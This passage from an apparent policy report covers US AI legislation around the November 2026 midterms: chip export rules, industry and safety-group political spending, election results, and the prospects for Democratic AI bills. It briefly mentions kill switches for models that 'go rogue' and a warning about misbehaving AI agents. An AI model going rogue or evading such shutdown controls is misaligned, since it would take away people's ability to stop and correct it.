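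The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions of some kind. A spy scandal and rivalry with China had produced more agreement than any of the frontier safety bills had attracted. Such a law would slow some AI development, but lawmakers would pass it to help the United States win the race, which is the opposite of the reason pause campaigners give. The Commerce Department had already issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad.

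### The midterms

The elections on 3 November were the first chance to see how AI would affect a national campaign. The technology industry had begun preparing in August 2025, when Leading the Future, a political spending group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

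One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Early advertisements from the group's network attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Opponents of his AI law evidently thought that voters in a Democratic primary would care more about immigration than about AI. That is consistent with the polls in which few voters named AI as their main concern, and it makes election results a poor measure of what voters think about AI rules.

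Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan showed that a major-party candidate could openly support a pause. The national swing to Democrats was so large, however, that it is impossible to tell whether that position won or lost him votes. Democrats took at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, won a 56 to 44 Senate majority and gained six governorships.

Lau and colleagues write that voters appeared to give lawmakers a mandate on AI, citing an exit poll in which more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But the economy still came first when exit pollsters asked voters to name a single issue. The AI bills may therefore depend on a majority that Democrats won mostly for other reasons, much as Leicht had warned in April.

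The result improves the chances of legislation. Committees with Democratic chairs can hold hearings that Republican leaders did not want, and Lieu, who sponsored the Kill Switch Act, joins the House Democratic leadership in January. Some Republicans are interested too. Moran co-chairs a new cross-party AI safety caucus of more than two dozen members, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

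Even with a majority, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also expects Democrats to struggle because legislation moves slowly, AI changes quickly, and Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry.

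Democrats have not agreed on a bill among themselves either. Besides the proposals from Trahan, Schiff and Sanders, Maria Cantwell has a framework for federal standards and testing. Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to obtain a public charter, as banks do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. In Kingdon's terms, there is now a recognised problem, a political opportunity and perhaps too many proposals.

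Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on its first day in January 2027 and Trump signed it the same day, most of its measures would not take effect until July 2028. That delay would be dangerous if Amodei was right to warn in September that misbehaving AI agents could become a serious threat within six to twelve months.
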